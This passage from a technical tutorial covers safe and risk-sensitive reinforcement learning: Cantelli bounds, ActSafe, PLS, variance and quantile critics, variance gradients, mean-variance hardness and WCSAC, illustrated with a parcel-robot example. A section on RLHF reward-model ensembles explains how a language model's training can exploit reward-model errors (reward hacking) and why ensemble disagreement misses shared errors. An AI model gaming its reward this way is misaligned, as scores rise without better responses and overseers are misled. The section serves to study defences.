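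- the learner has at least one safe policy to begin with;
- the dynamics and the cost change gradually as the state and action change;
- the environment's noise is Gaussian;
- the dynamics are smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process to give valid error bounds.

Here δ is the chance that the error bounds fail, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that 95% of episodes stay within budget. The guarantee limits only the mean cost, so Route B would satisfy it with a budget of 25.

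ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty incurred some safety cost but reached a higher reward.

For control from camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and add a penalty to the cost at each step:

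cost + λ × disagreement among the predicted next states.

This penalty adds up deviations over the steps, which is easier to defend for model uncertainty than for independent noise, because a mistaken model tends to be mistaken at many steps of the same episode. A suitable λ would make the penalized cost an upper bound, but As and colleagues tune λ by hand. They also allow 200,000 steps of data collection, out of 5 million, before safety counts, so the proof does not cover this version. It had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, usually at a small loss of reward. In another test, they trained policies in one simulated environment and then changed the motor gearing and floor damping. Versions without the uncertainty penalty did not always stay safe afterward.

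#### Safety from training to deployment

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi et al., 2025) applies the bound to the cost itself. Its method, PLS, first trains a policy on recorded data, so no unsafe action occurs during this stage. The policy takes a target return and a target cost as inputs and is meant to produce episodes that match them, but it often misses these targets. On a task in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, the policy's mean cost was 2.23 times the budget even though its target cost equaled the budget.

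PLS corrects this by adjusting only the two targets. It runs the policy at a few settings, measures the average return and cost, and fits a Gaussian process to each. It then tries a new setting only if the upper bound on its expected cost,

μ + ασ,

is within budget, or if the setting is close enough to one whose bound leaves room. Here σ is the uncertainty about the mean cost, which shrinks as PLS collects data. The multiplier α has to cover every candidate setting in every round. With 100 candidates and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the formula of Wachi and colleagues gives α = 4.0 in the first round and 5.0 in the tenth. These values resemble Cantelli's k of 4.36 for a 95% requirement, but they concern errors in the estimated mean and put no limit on how many episodes go over budget.

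PLS's guarantee has the same form as ActSafe's. With high probability, every setting that PLS tries has an expected cost within budget. The guarantee requires one setting known to be safe, a known limit on how fast the expected cost changes between settings, and Gaussian errors in the measured costs. The last assumption can fail, as on Route B, where the average cost over ten episodes would be exactly 0 about 35% of the time because no forklifts would appear.

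In tests on nine simulated robot tasks, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose mean cost was within budget on every task. On the circle task, changing the targets reduced the mean cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the budget, while the normalized reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may still occur, since the guarantee is probabilistic and the Gaussian process may be inaccurate.

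Neither method limits chance variation. A designer who also needs to limit the probability of going over budget could compute μ + kσ for the episode cost in every plausible environment and require the highest value to be within budget. The total chance of going over budget is then at most Cantelli's ε plus the chance that the true environment is not among the plausible ones. For Route B at k = 3, the model with a 12% chance of forklifts gives 12 + 3 × 32.5, or about 109.

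### Disagreement among reward models

Some developers of language models use a similar penalty on the reward side. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model trains to score well on it. Training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that scores rise while the responses get no better. One defense is to train several reward models and use

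mean score − λ × variance of the scores.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this as one of two ways to combine an ensemble's scores; the other is to take the lowest score. The formula is meant to make the language model avoid responses whose quality is uncertain. It has no budget and does not guarantee any probability of safety.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for λ. Training already includes a penalty, with weight β, on moving away from the original language model. They imagine an adversary that can lower the reward but pays a similar price for departing from the ensemble's distribution. The worst-case reward is

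−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward. If r is Gaussian, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 1/(2β).

The formula can be very inaccurate for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. At β = 0.05, the variance formula gives −0.8, which is lower than any model's score, while the exact expression gives 0.08. Estimating the variance from a small ensemble adds further error. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at about 71% for five models.

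Disagreement also misses any mistake that all the models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate this effect for models whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. With five models and independent errors, the error of the mean score has 20% of a single model's error variance, and the expected disagreement is 80% of it. At ρ = 0.8, these figures are 84% and 16%. The penalty therefore shrinks as correlation rises, even though the mean score becomes less reliable. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so detecting one requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

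The same problem can affect ensembles that predict an environment, including the one in ActSafe's image-based version. If the training data contain no episodes with forklifts, all the models may predict a clear bay, and the disagreement penalty will then be close to zero.

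## Estimating the mean and variance of cost

Cantelli's guarantee holds for the true mean and standard deviation, but a learner has only estimates. The simplest approach is to run the policy for a batch of episodes, add up the cost of each one and compute the mean and variance of the totals. These estimates describe the policy as a whole, so we can't tell from them which actions made the cost vary, and they go out of date whenever the policy changes. Many methods therefore train a critic to predict the mean and spread of future cost from each state.

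### An equation for the second moment

Write X for the future cost from state s, c for the cost of the current step, and X′ for the future cost from the next state, s′. With a discount factor γ, X = c + γX′. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for the expected future cost V, which links the value at one state to the value at the next:

V(s) = E[c + γV(s′)].

The second moment, M(s) = E[X²], has an equation of the same kind. Squaring X gives

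X² = c² + 2γcX′ + γ²X′².

In a Markov decision process, the future cost depends on the past only through s′. Inside the expectation, V(s′) can therefore replace X′, and M(s′) can replace X′²:

M(s) = E[c² + 2γcV(s′) + γ²M(s′)].

The variance of the future cost is then M(s) − V(s)².

Suppose Route B has two steps. On the first, the robot drives to the loading bay at no cost. On the second, it crosses the bay, at a cost of 100 if there are forklifts and 0 otherwise. Without discounting (γ = 1), V is 100 and M is 10,000 in the forklift state, and both are 0 in the clear state. At the start, V = 0.1 × 100 = 10 and M = 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, so the variance is 1,000 − 10² = 900, as before.

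The middle term matters when the current step has a cost. If the drive to the bay always costs 5, V rises to 15 and M to 25 + 2 × 5 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,125. The variance is still 1,125 − 15² = 900, because a fixed cost adds no spread. Omitting the middle term would incorrectly give 800.

The second moment also gives the correct variance when episodes begin in different states, provided the designer averages M and V over the starting states before computing M − V². If the robot can see the bay from the start, this again gives 1,000 − 10² = 900.

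### Learning both moments

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns these equations into updates. After each step, the learner moves V(s) a fraction of the way toward the target c + γV(s′), and M(s) a fraction of the way toward the target c² + 2γcV(s′) + γ²M(s′). Building these targets from the current estimates for s′ is called bootstrapping.

*Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) develops this approach for undiscounted episodes, the case that applies when the budget is on an episode's total cost. It represents V and M as weighted sums of state features and gives two ways to find the weights. TD(0) adjusts the weights a little after each episode. Least-squares TD (LSTD) computes averages over a batch of episodes and solves linear equations for the weights of V, then uses V to solve for the weights of M.

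Tamar and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the same weights with probability 1. The proofs assume that every episode eventually ends, that the policy can reach every state and that no feature is redundant. TD(0) also needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The weights may not give the true V and M, because the features may not be able to represent them. The combined error is at most 1/(1 − β) times the error of the closest fit that the features allow. Here β < 1 limits how much of the distance between two estimates remains after the equations are applied to both. At β = 0.9, the bound is ten times the error of the closest fit.

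In their main experiment, a ball had to pass through a maze and lost one point per step. LSTD estimated the standard deviation of the return across the whole maze from 3,000 episodes. Computing it separately at 2,500 positions, with 500 episodes from each, took 1,250,000 episodes. The expected return fell roughly in line with distance from the target, but the return varied more in one area before the first turn than at the position farthest from the target.

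Estimating the variance of cost can take much more data than estimating the mean. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, studies TD learning with a separate estimate for each state. The amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows as H³ for the mean and H⁵ for the variance, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles H, which multiplies the two amounts by 8 and 32. Part of the gap arises because the variance can be much larger than the mean. If each step costs at most 1, the mean can reach H and the variance H²/4, so the same absolute error is a smaller share of the variance.

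### When the variance comes out negative

Subtracting one large estimate from another can give a negative variance estimate. Suppose a policy's cost has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, so M = 401. If the critic's estimate of V is just 1% too high, at 20.2, the estimated variance M − V² is 401 − 408.04 = −7.04. The standard deviation is then undefined, and a program that replaces negative variances with 0 treats the policy's cost as if it never varied.

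The estimated variance can be negative even without noise in the data. Tamar and colleagues took a chain of 30 states in which each step moves forward with a probability of 70% and back with a probability of 30%. They solved the equations exactly, using a straight line to approximate V and a parabola to approximate M, and the variance was negative in the last two states. They prevent this by requiring M ≥ V² at chosen states, which is a linear constraint on the weights of M once V is fixed. The constraint rules out negative variance only at those states, and it does not make the estimate accurate.

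Another remedy is to learn the variance directly. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, use an equation that, for the full discounted total, is

σ²(s) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(s′)], with δ = c + γV(s′) − V(s).

At the start of Route B, δ is 90 if there are forklifts and −10 if not, so the average of δ² is 0.1 × 8,100 + 0.9 × 100 = 900. If each state has its own direct estimate, starting at zero, the estimate can't become negative, because it only averages squares. Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct and subtraction methods on a chain of four steps with random rewards. When V learned ten times as fast as M, the subtraction method's variance estimate fell well below zero, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value.

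An inaccurate V still distorts both estimates. If the critic puts V at 20 at the start of Route B, subtraction gives 1,000 − 400 = 600, and averaging the squared errors gives 0.1 × 80² + 0.9 × 20² = 1,000. In this case, the direct method is the more cautious one because it overestimates the variance.

### A Gaussian critic

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) trains one neural network, the critic, to output the mean and variance of the future return for each state and action. The method works the same way for costs. The network applies log(1 + eˣ) to the variance output to keep it positive. The critic treats the future return as Gaussian, so the program can compute CVaR directly from the mean and variance.

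The target for the mean is the usual c + γV(s′). Replacing M with σ² + V² in the second-moment equation gives the target for the variance:

(c + γV(s′))² + γ²σ²(s′) − V(s)².

The loss is the squared Wasserstein distance between the predicted and target distributions, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. For two Gaussians it is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

This loss can make σ far too small when the next state is random. If the program trains on one recorded step at a time, minimizing the loss makes σ the average of the target standard deviations. The correct value is the square root of the average target variance, which is larger. At the start of Route B, the variance target is 100² − 10² = 9,900 if there are forklifts and −100 if there are none. These average 900, the correct variance. But the loss uses standard deviations, and −100 has no real square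 root, so the program must replace it with a valid number such as 0. The target for σ is then 99.5 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest, so σ becomes 9.95, a third of the true value of 30. At k = 3, Route B would score 39.8 instead of 100. A squared-error loss on the variance itself would give σ = 31.5, even with the same replacement.

Tang and colleagues prove a result about their policy update for a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment. The sampled targets are exact in that case, but the return also has no variance.

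They defend the Gaussian assumption on two grounds. In their driving simulator, a collision has a fixed penalty of 50, so losses are limited. The assumption also applies to each state and action separately, so the distribution of returns from a state can still have several peaks if the policy varies its actions. But a limit on losses does not make their distribution Gaussian. Route B's cost is also limited, yet the Gaussian formula badly underestimates its CVaR.

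During a simulated left turn, the critic's estimate of the standard deviation rose as the car crossed the path of an oncoming vehicle and fell as it completed the turn. The estimate responded to danger, but this does not show that its size was accurate.

Anyone who reuses the method should check the CVaR coefficient, which Tang and colleagues print as φ(α)/Φ(α). The correct form is φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. At α = 0.1, the printed version gives 0.74 instead of 1.755, and it never exceeds 0.80.

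### A quantile critic

A quantile critic estimates quantiles of the future cost without assuming a particular shape for its distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a network that takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and outputs the τ-quantile of the future cost. The target is c plus γ times a randomly chosen quantile at the next state. The loss multiplies the error by τ if the estimate is below the target and by 1 − τ if it is above. For the 90% quantile, an underestimate therefore counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the estimate up until about 90% of the targets lie below it. Unlike the Gaussian critic's loss, this loss works with individual recorded steps.

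The mean is the average of the quantiles over all values of τ, and the variance is their average squared distance from the mean. With ten evenly spaced quantiles for Route B, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, nine are 0 and one is 100, which gives the correct mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30. With five, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, all are 0, so the estimated mean and standard deviation are both 0. Even 32 evenly spaced quantiles miss an event with a probability of 1%, because the highest is at 98.4%.

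Keswani and colleagues need only CVaR, so they draw quantiles from the worst α fraction of the cost distribution and average them. Estimating the standard deviation requires quantiles from the whole distribution. Kim and colleagues, who constrain the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, train their quantile critic on multi-step targets.

### Using the spread of the value estimates

The stated objective in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* is the expected return minus β times the variance of the return, but the method measures spread from the value estimates themselves instead of using a variance critic. It does this in one of two ways. Random scaling tracks how much each estimate has fluctuated during training. Bootstrapping, in a different sense from the one above, keeps ten extra copies of the value estimates, updates each on a random half of the steps and takes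 the variance between the copies.

Both methods measure the spread of an estimated mean, not the spread of the returns. The ten copies all learn the same expected return, so if the step size shrinks toward zero, as the convergence proof requires, the differences between their estimates do too, however much the returns vary. Random scaling is more closely tied to chance variation, because noisy rewards keep moving the value estimates.

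The penalty also differs from the one in the stated objective. The method applies it at every step, inside the Bellman target:

r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) − βσ̂(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward and Q(s, a) is the value estimate for action a in state s. The symbol σ̂ suggests a standard deviation, but it stands for an estimated variance with a cap on its size. These penalties add up over the episode. Suppose Route B's return has a variance of 900 and, after the start, the robot passes through ten states before it can see whether the bay is clear. Even if σ̂ were the exact variance of the future return, it would be 900 in each of those states. Without discounting, the penalty at the start would total 9,000β, while the stated objective subtracts only 900β.

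The convergence proof requires the penalty to be bounded but does not require it to be accurate. The proof therefore shows that training converges, but the resulting policy may not be a good one when judged by the true variance.

The method can still make returns less variable. In a simulator of superconducting-wire production, built from real sensor data, random scaling with β = 0.01 cut the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52 and lowered the mean return by about 4%, but bootstrapping with the same β raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55. For a constraint such as μ + kσ ≤ d, the designer would still have to estimate σ some other way.

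### Early estimates, rare events and discounting

Bootstrapped targets carry errors from one state to another. Suppose the estimates of V and M for Route B start at 0 and each update moves them a tenth of the way toward their targets. After five visits to the forklift state, which take about 50 episodes, V there is 41 and M is 4,095. Even if the start state's estimates fully reflect these values, they imply a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 19.8. At k = 3, Route B then scores 63.5 instead of 100 and wrongly passes a budget of 65. If the initial estimates were too high, the early errors would be on the side of caution instead.

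No estimator can recover events that are missing from the data. If a small batch of Route B episodes happens to include no forklifts, the estimated mean and standard deviation are both 0. Rarer events are harder still, and they can account for nearly all the variance. If forklifts appeared in 1% of episodes and cost 1,000, the mean would still be 10, but the standard deviation would be 99.5, and 99% of the variance would come from that 1% of episodes. A batch of 100 episodes would miss them all 37% of the time. (Final tests of a trained policy face the same problem.)

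Reusing data from a different policy can make estimation harder. One correction weights each step by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) warns that the corrected return can have infinite variance. For example, if the new policy always takes an action that the old one took half the time, the ratio is 2 or 0 with equal chance, and its square averages 2. At γ = 0.99, each further step multiplies the second moment by about 1.96, so the second moment grows without limit in a task with no end.

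Discounting causes a bias that more data cannot remove. If the loading bay is 100 steps from the start and γ = 0.99, an accurate critic estimates a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 11 for the discounted cost. At k = 3, Route B therefore scores 36.6 and passes a budget of 40 that was set for undiscounted cost. Setting γ = 1 removes the mismatch when episodes are sure to end, although longer horizons need more data.

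The earlier algorithm WCSAC uses its critic's cost estimate both to choose actions and to adjust the multiplier λ. Keswani and colleagues train their critic with γ = 0.99 but adjust λ using undiscounted costs from recent episodes. If late costs push the CVaR of those episodes over budget, λ rises even if the critic's estimate is low. But the critic still guides the choice of actions, and it gives late costs too little weight.

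### Critic error and the safety margin

Keswani and colleagues also calculate how far a critic's error can distort CVaR. Let δ now be the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles over all values of τ. Then the true CVaR at level α exceeds the estimate by at most

δ/√α.

The proof considers the worst case, in which all the error is in the tail. The average squared error over all quantiles is δ², so over the worst α fraction it is at most δ²/α, and the average error there is at most δ/√α. Suppose a critic estimates the cost of Route B's forklift episodes as 80 instead of 100 and makes no other errors. Then δ = √(0.1 × 20²), or about 6.3, and at α = 0.1 the bound is 20, exactly the amount by which the critic underestimates CVaR.

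With δ = 2 and α = 0.1, a policy with an estimated CVaR of 25 could have a true CVaR of up to 31.3. To be sure of staying within a budget of 25, the designer would have to train with a budget of 18.7. At α = 0.01, the margin would be 20 and the training budget 5.

The same margin works for Cantelli's constraint. If the quantile error has average a and standard deviation b, then a² + b² = δ². The estimated mean is off by |a| and the estimated standard deviation by at most b, so μ + kσ is off by at most |a| + kb. This can't exceed δ√(1 + k²), which equals δ/√ε for Cantelli's k. For a 95% requirement, the margin is about 4.5δ.

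Keswani and colleagues leave the margin out of their experiments because the bound is a worst case and because computing δ requires the true cost distribution, which is unknown. They also argue that δ stayed small, because the critic's training loss quickly fell to a low level. The experiments used α = 0.5, so the margin would have been only 1.4δ.

However, the training loss is weak evidence about δ. It compares the critic with targets that come partly from the critic itself, and only on recorded data. If the data contain no forklift episodes, a critic that always predicts 0 has zero loss, whereas a perfect critic trained on complete data has a positive loss because the cost varies. A better check is to run new episodes and compare their total costs with the critic's predictions from the same starting states, using the same discount factor for both.

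## Updating the policy and setting the penalty

The learner can use estimates of μ and σ to check whether a policy satisfies a constraint. To work out how to change a policy that fails, it also needs the gradient of the variance, which is harder to estimate than the gradient of the mean.

### The gradient of the variance

Write G for an episode's total, either its return or its cost. Since Var(G) = E[G²] − E[G]², the chain rule gives

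∇Var(G) = ∇E[G²] − 2E[G]∇E[G].

Both gradients on the right follow from the usual policy gradient formula. If z is the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over the steps of an episode, then ∇E[G] = E[Gz] and ∇E[G²] = E[G²z].

Suppose the parcel robot takes Route B with probability p and Route A otherwise, and p is the policy's only parameter. The mean cost is 20 − 10p and the mean squared cost is 400 + 600p. The gradient of the variance is

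600 − 2(20 − 10p)(−10) = 1,000 − 200p,

or 900 at p = 0.5. It is positive because Route B makes the cost more variable.

A single episode gives an unbiased estimate of E[G²z], but not of the product E[G] · E[Gz]. If the learner takes both factors from the same episode, their product is G²z, which averages to E[G²z] instead. Its estimate of the whole gradient is then G²z − 2G²z = −G²z. In the example, this estimate averages −600, so a learner trying to reduce the variance would take Route B more often. Tamar and colleagues compare the difficulty to estimating a variance from one observation.

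Larger batches shrink the error, because multiplying two averages from the same n episodes pairs each episode with all n, and only one of those n pairs matches the episode with itself. The estimate in the example averages 900 − 1,500/n, which is 750 for ten episodes and 870 for 50. The learner can remove the bias altogether by estimating E[G] from half the batch and ∇E[G] from the other half, a method called double sampling. Luo and colleagues point out that separate episodes are enough for this, although some earlier work held that it requires a simulator that can draw two next states from the same state.

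### Learning at two speeds

The algorithm of Tamar and colleagues updates the policy after every episode and needs no second batch. It keeps running estimates of the mean, m, and the variance, v:

m ← m + a(G − m)

v ← v + a(G² − m² − v).

To maximize the expected return while keeping its variance below a limit L, it then changes the policy parameters by

θ ← θ + b[G − λg′(v − L)(G² − 2mG)]z.

Here a and b are step sizes, and g(x) is the square of x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so there is no penalty while the variance is within its limit. The running mean m comes from earlier episodes, so multiplying it by the current Gz does not combine two values from the same episode. But m is accurate only if the policy changes slowly. Tamar and colleagues therefore make b shrink faster than a, so that b/a goes to zero. They prove that, with suitable step sizes and a smooth objective, the policy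 converges to a local optimum of the penalized objective.

The penalized optimum slightly violates the variance limit L. If allowing one more unit of variance would increase the return by q, the variance at the optimum exceeds L by q/(2λ), so a larger λ brings it closer to L.

A local optimum can also be a very bad policy. Tamar and colleagues describe a task with two choices in a row, each worth +1 or −1. Always choosing +1 returns 2, always choosing −1 returns −2, and choosing each once returns 0, all with zero variance. Any other mean return between −2 and 2 requires the policy to randomize. If the policy chooses +1 with probability p each time, its mean return is 4p − 2 and its variance is 8p(1 − p). If the objective is the mean minus the variance, its gradient is 16p − 4, so a learner that starts below p = 0.25 ends up at −2, the worst possible return.

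A small penalty avoids this trap. At a weight below 0.5, the gradient is positive for every p, and once the policy always chooses +1, the designer can raise the weight without changing that choice. Tamar and colleagues suggest this kind of schedule for λ, with each round starting from the previous round's solution.

Tamar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated portfolio. The investor can keep money in a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate, or move a fixed fraction of it into an asset that pays a changing rate, sometimes defaults and can't be sold before it matures. The reward is the logarithm of the investment return at each step. Maximizing the mean alone produced a risky policy with higher gains than the one trained with a variance limit of 20. A third policy maximized the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, and almost never bought the risky asset.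 One likely reason is that a small positive return with almost no variance has a very large Sharpe ratio. They concluded that other risk measures might be more prudent. They did not test the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, though they note that their method extends to it.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The gradient of the standard deviation has an extra factor:

∇σ = ∇Var(G) / (2σ).

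Maximizing J − kσ therefore has the same effect, at any given moment, as penalizing the variance with a weight of k/(2σ). This weight grows as the policy becomes steadier. At k = 3, it is 0.05 when σ = 30, 0.5 when σ = 3 and 50 when σ = 0.03.

The factor grows without limit as σ approaches zero. For the robot that takes Route B with probability p, the slope of σ is 20.6 at p = 0.5 and 1,581 at p = 0.0001. A neural network partly offsets this, because its parameters have less effect on p as p approaches zero. The offset works for exact gradients, but a learner divides one noisy estimate by another. If the true σ is 3 and the critic's estimate is 0.1, the variance part of the update is 30 times too large.

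The usual safeguard is to add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. Canary's squared constraint has no square root, so it avoids the problem. For the Sharpe ratio, which has the same factor, Tamar and colleagues assume that the variance never falls below some positive value. In the portfolio task, they ensure this by giving each action a minimum probability.

### Plans that stop being best halfway through

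Because variance does not add up over steps, the best next action can depend on what the policy has already earned.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The player can end the game at once with nothing, or accept a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. After the gamble, the player can collect another 1 or decline it. The total must have zero variance. The best plan is to gamble and then collect the extra 1 only if the gamble paid nothing, so the total is always 1. A policy without memory of the gamble's result has to refuse the gamble and earn nothing.

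The plan is best at the start, but a player who has just won has no reason to follow it, because collecting would add 1 at no risk. This is called time inconsistency. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that it can lead a decision maker with unexpectedly high early rewards to seek losses later, to keep the variance small.

A cost constraint can create a similar incentive. At k = 4.36, Route B scores 140.8. Suppose that whenever the robot finds the bay clear, it then deliberately scrapes the shelving at a cost of 20. The mean rises from 10 to 28, but σ falls from 30 to 24, so the score improves to 132.6.

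A variance limit can also favor random policies. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a reward with a mean and variance of 1. If the variance limit is 0.5, the only deterministic policy allowed gets no reward, but a policy that takes the second action 29% of the time stays within the limit and gets an average reward of 0.29. The second action is still just as risky each time the policy takes it.

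### Why no fast exact method is likely

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance. No known method can decide this quickly for every task.

The proof starts from one of those problems, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the list into a decision task. Half of all episodes end immediately with a total of 0. The other half pass through one state for each number, where the policy chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. Since half of the episodes total 0, the variance is zero only if the others total 0 too, which requires the gains to equal the losses. The policy can do this for the list 3, 5, 8 by gaining 3 and 5 and losing 8, but no choice works for 3, 5, 9. Determining whether a zero-variance policy exists therefore solves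 the original problem.

The problem's difficulty depends on what the policy can observe. If its inputs include the total reward so far, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the rewards, so they are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. If its inputs are only the time and the current state, the problem remains NP-hard even with small numbers. An ordinary policy network falls in the second case unless the designer adds the accumulated return or cost to its inputs.

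### The 2025 finite-horizon algorithm

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, make the problem manageable by guessing the mean. The average squared distance from a number y is smallest when y is the mean, where it equals the variance. Maximizing the mean minus λ times the variance is therefore the same as maximizing

E[G − λ(G − y)²]

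over both the policy and y.

For a fixed y, this is the expected value of a function of the total, and dynamic programming can optimize it if the state also includes the amount still needed to reach y. That amount starts at y and falls by each reward received. At the end of the episode, the penalty is λ times the square of the amount left. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current y, sets y to that policy's mean return and repeats until neither changes. The running mean m in the two-speed algorithm has the same role as y.

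In the gambling example with λ = 2, suppose y = 1. After a win the remaining amount is 0, so collecting another 1 would earn 1 but add a penalty of 2. After a loss the remaining amount is 1, and collecting it removes the penalty. The algorithm finds the best policy, whose mean is 1, and stops. But if it starts from the policy that refuses the gamble, y is 0 and every other policy scores below zero, so it keeps that policy and scores 0 instead of 1.

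Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm stops at a local optimum after finitely many rounds. They guarantee a global optimum only if the next state and the reward are linear in the current state and action, and the sets of allowed states and actions are convex. Choosing a portfolio over several periods meets these conditions. In a test with four periods, three risky assets and one riskless asset, the algorithm reached the known best solution from all five starting values of y. It also found the global optimum in a queueing problem, but only local optima in an inventory problem.

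The method requires a model of the environment. It does not contradict the NP-hardness result, because the number of possible running totals can double with every step. The method penalizes the variance, but to penalize the standard deviation σ instead, the designer would have to guess a second number, s, because σ is the smallest value of (Var(G)/s + s)/2 over all positive s.

*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives an algorithm that always finds the global optimum in tasks with no end, where the penalty is on the long-run variance of the reward at each step. The algorithm also guesses the mean, and it uses each solution to rule out whole groups of worse policies. As with reward volatility, the result has little bearing on a budget for a whole episode.

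### Worst-case soft actor-critic

None of these exact methods suits a robot with a neural network policy and an unknown environment. The two-speed algorithm does, but it uses each episode only once. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced worst-case soft actor-critic, which is off-policy, so it can learn from data gathered by earlier policies. It constrains the Gaussian CVaR of the cost. It builds on soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring.

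Each round of training has these steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer and updates two reward critics. It uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.
3. It updates two more networks, one for the mean future cost Q_C and one for its variance V_C.
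4. For each state in the batch, it draws an action from the current policy and computes the Gaussian CVaR of the future cost, Γ = Q_C + √V_C · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.
5. It changes the policy to reduce the average of β log π(a | s) − Q_R + λΓ, where Q_R is the reward estimate and β is the weight on randomness.
6. It adjusts β to keep the policy's randomness above a chosen minimum.
7. It adjusts the multiplier λ to reduce the average of λ(d − Γ), so λ rises when Γ is over budget and falls when it is under.

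The program also keeps slowly changing copies of the critics and uses them to compute training targets, which makes the targets more stable.

The policy update needs no double sampling, because the critics provide both the variance and its gradient with respect to the action. Differentiating the square root still introduces a factor of 1/(2σ). WCSAC trains its variance network with the same Wasserstein loss as *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, so it too can underestimate σ when the next state is random.

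Yang and colleagues use a simple example to show the weakness of limiting only the mean cost. An agent chooses twice whether to move, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which gives neither. The budget is 1.95. A method that constrains the mean cost learns to move about 90% of the time. After a first move, the expected total cost is 1.9, which is within budget, but the total is 2, which is over budget, in 81% of episodes.

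WCSAC at α = 0.1 would reject this policy, because Γ after the first move is 1.9 + 1.755 × 0.3, or about 2.43. It would accept a policy that always makes the first move and makes the second 22% of the time, for which Γ is just under 1.95. That policy still goes over budget in 22% of episodes, and its true CVaR is 2, which the Gaussian formula underestimates. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, acknowledges that the Gaussian critic may underestimate cost and adds a quantile critic that leads to more cautious behavior.

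The multiplier update also has a weakness. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one that keeps Γ within budget at every step, but the 2021 algorithm updates λ using the average of Γ over the states in the buffer. If the parcel robot can see the bay from the start, Γ for Route B averages only 10 over the starting states, so with a budget of 25, λ falls. States late in an episode, when little future cost remains, also lower the average.

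A random policy makes the cost more variable, so Yang and colleagues recommend a low minimum, or no minimum, for randomness in safety-critical tasks.

### Two weights with different jobs

The risk weight k and the multiplier λ are easy to confuse when training goes wrong. With the constraint μ + kσ ≤ d, the policy follows the gradient of

J − λ(μ + kσ − d).

The required probability determines k, so lowering k to improve the return weakens the requirement. The multiplier only sets how strongly the learner enforces the requirement, and the algorithm can adjust it during training.

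An adjustable multiplier can oscillate. Suppose WCSAC has a budget of 25, and Route B earns 5 more than Route A. At α = 0.1, Γ is 62.65 for Route B and 20 for Route A, so Route A has the lower loss once λ exceeds 5/42.65, or 0.117. With a step size of 0.001, λ rises by about 0.038 per update while the robot uses Route B and falls by 0.005 while it uses Route A. If the policy switches immediately whenever λ crosses 0.117, it returns to Route B about once every eight or nine updates. In practice, the policy and the critic take time to respond, so λ overshoots and the swings get larger.

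Inaccurate cost estimates make this worse. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) identifies them as the cause of unstable multipliers in earlier off-policy algorithms. The designer can use a smaller step size for λ or adjust λ using the costs of recent complete episodes.

### When the penalty stops learning

Luo and colleagues argue that variance penalties can prevent a policy from learning its task at all. Their first objection is that the term G²z makes the gradient estimate sensitive to the size of the returns. If the designer multiplies every reward by a small factor c, they must also divide the variance weight by c to keep the same objective, and the sensitivity is then unchanged.

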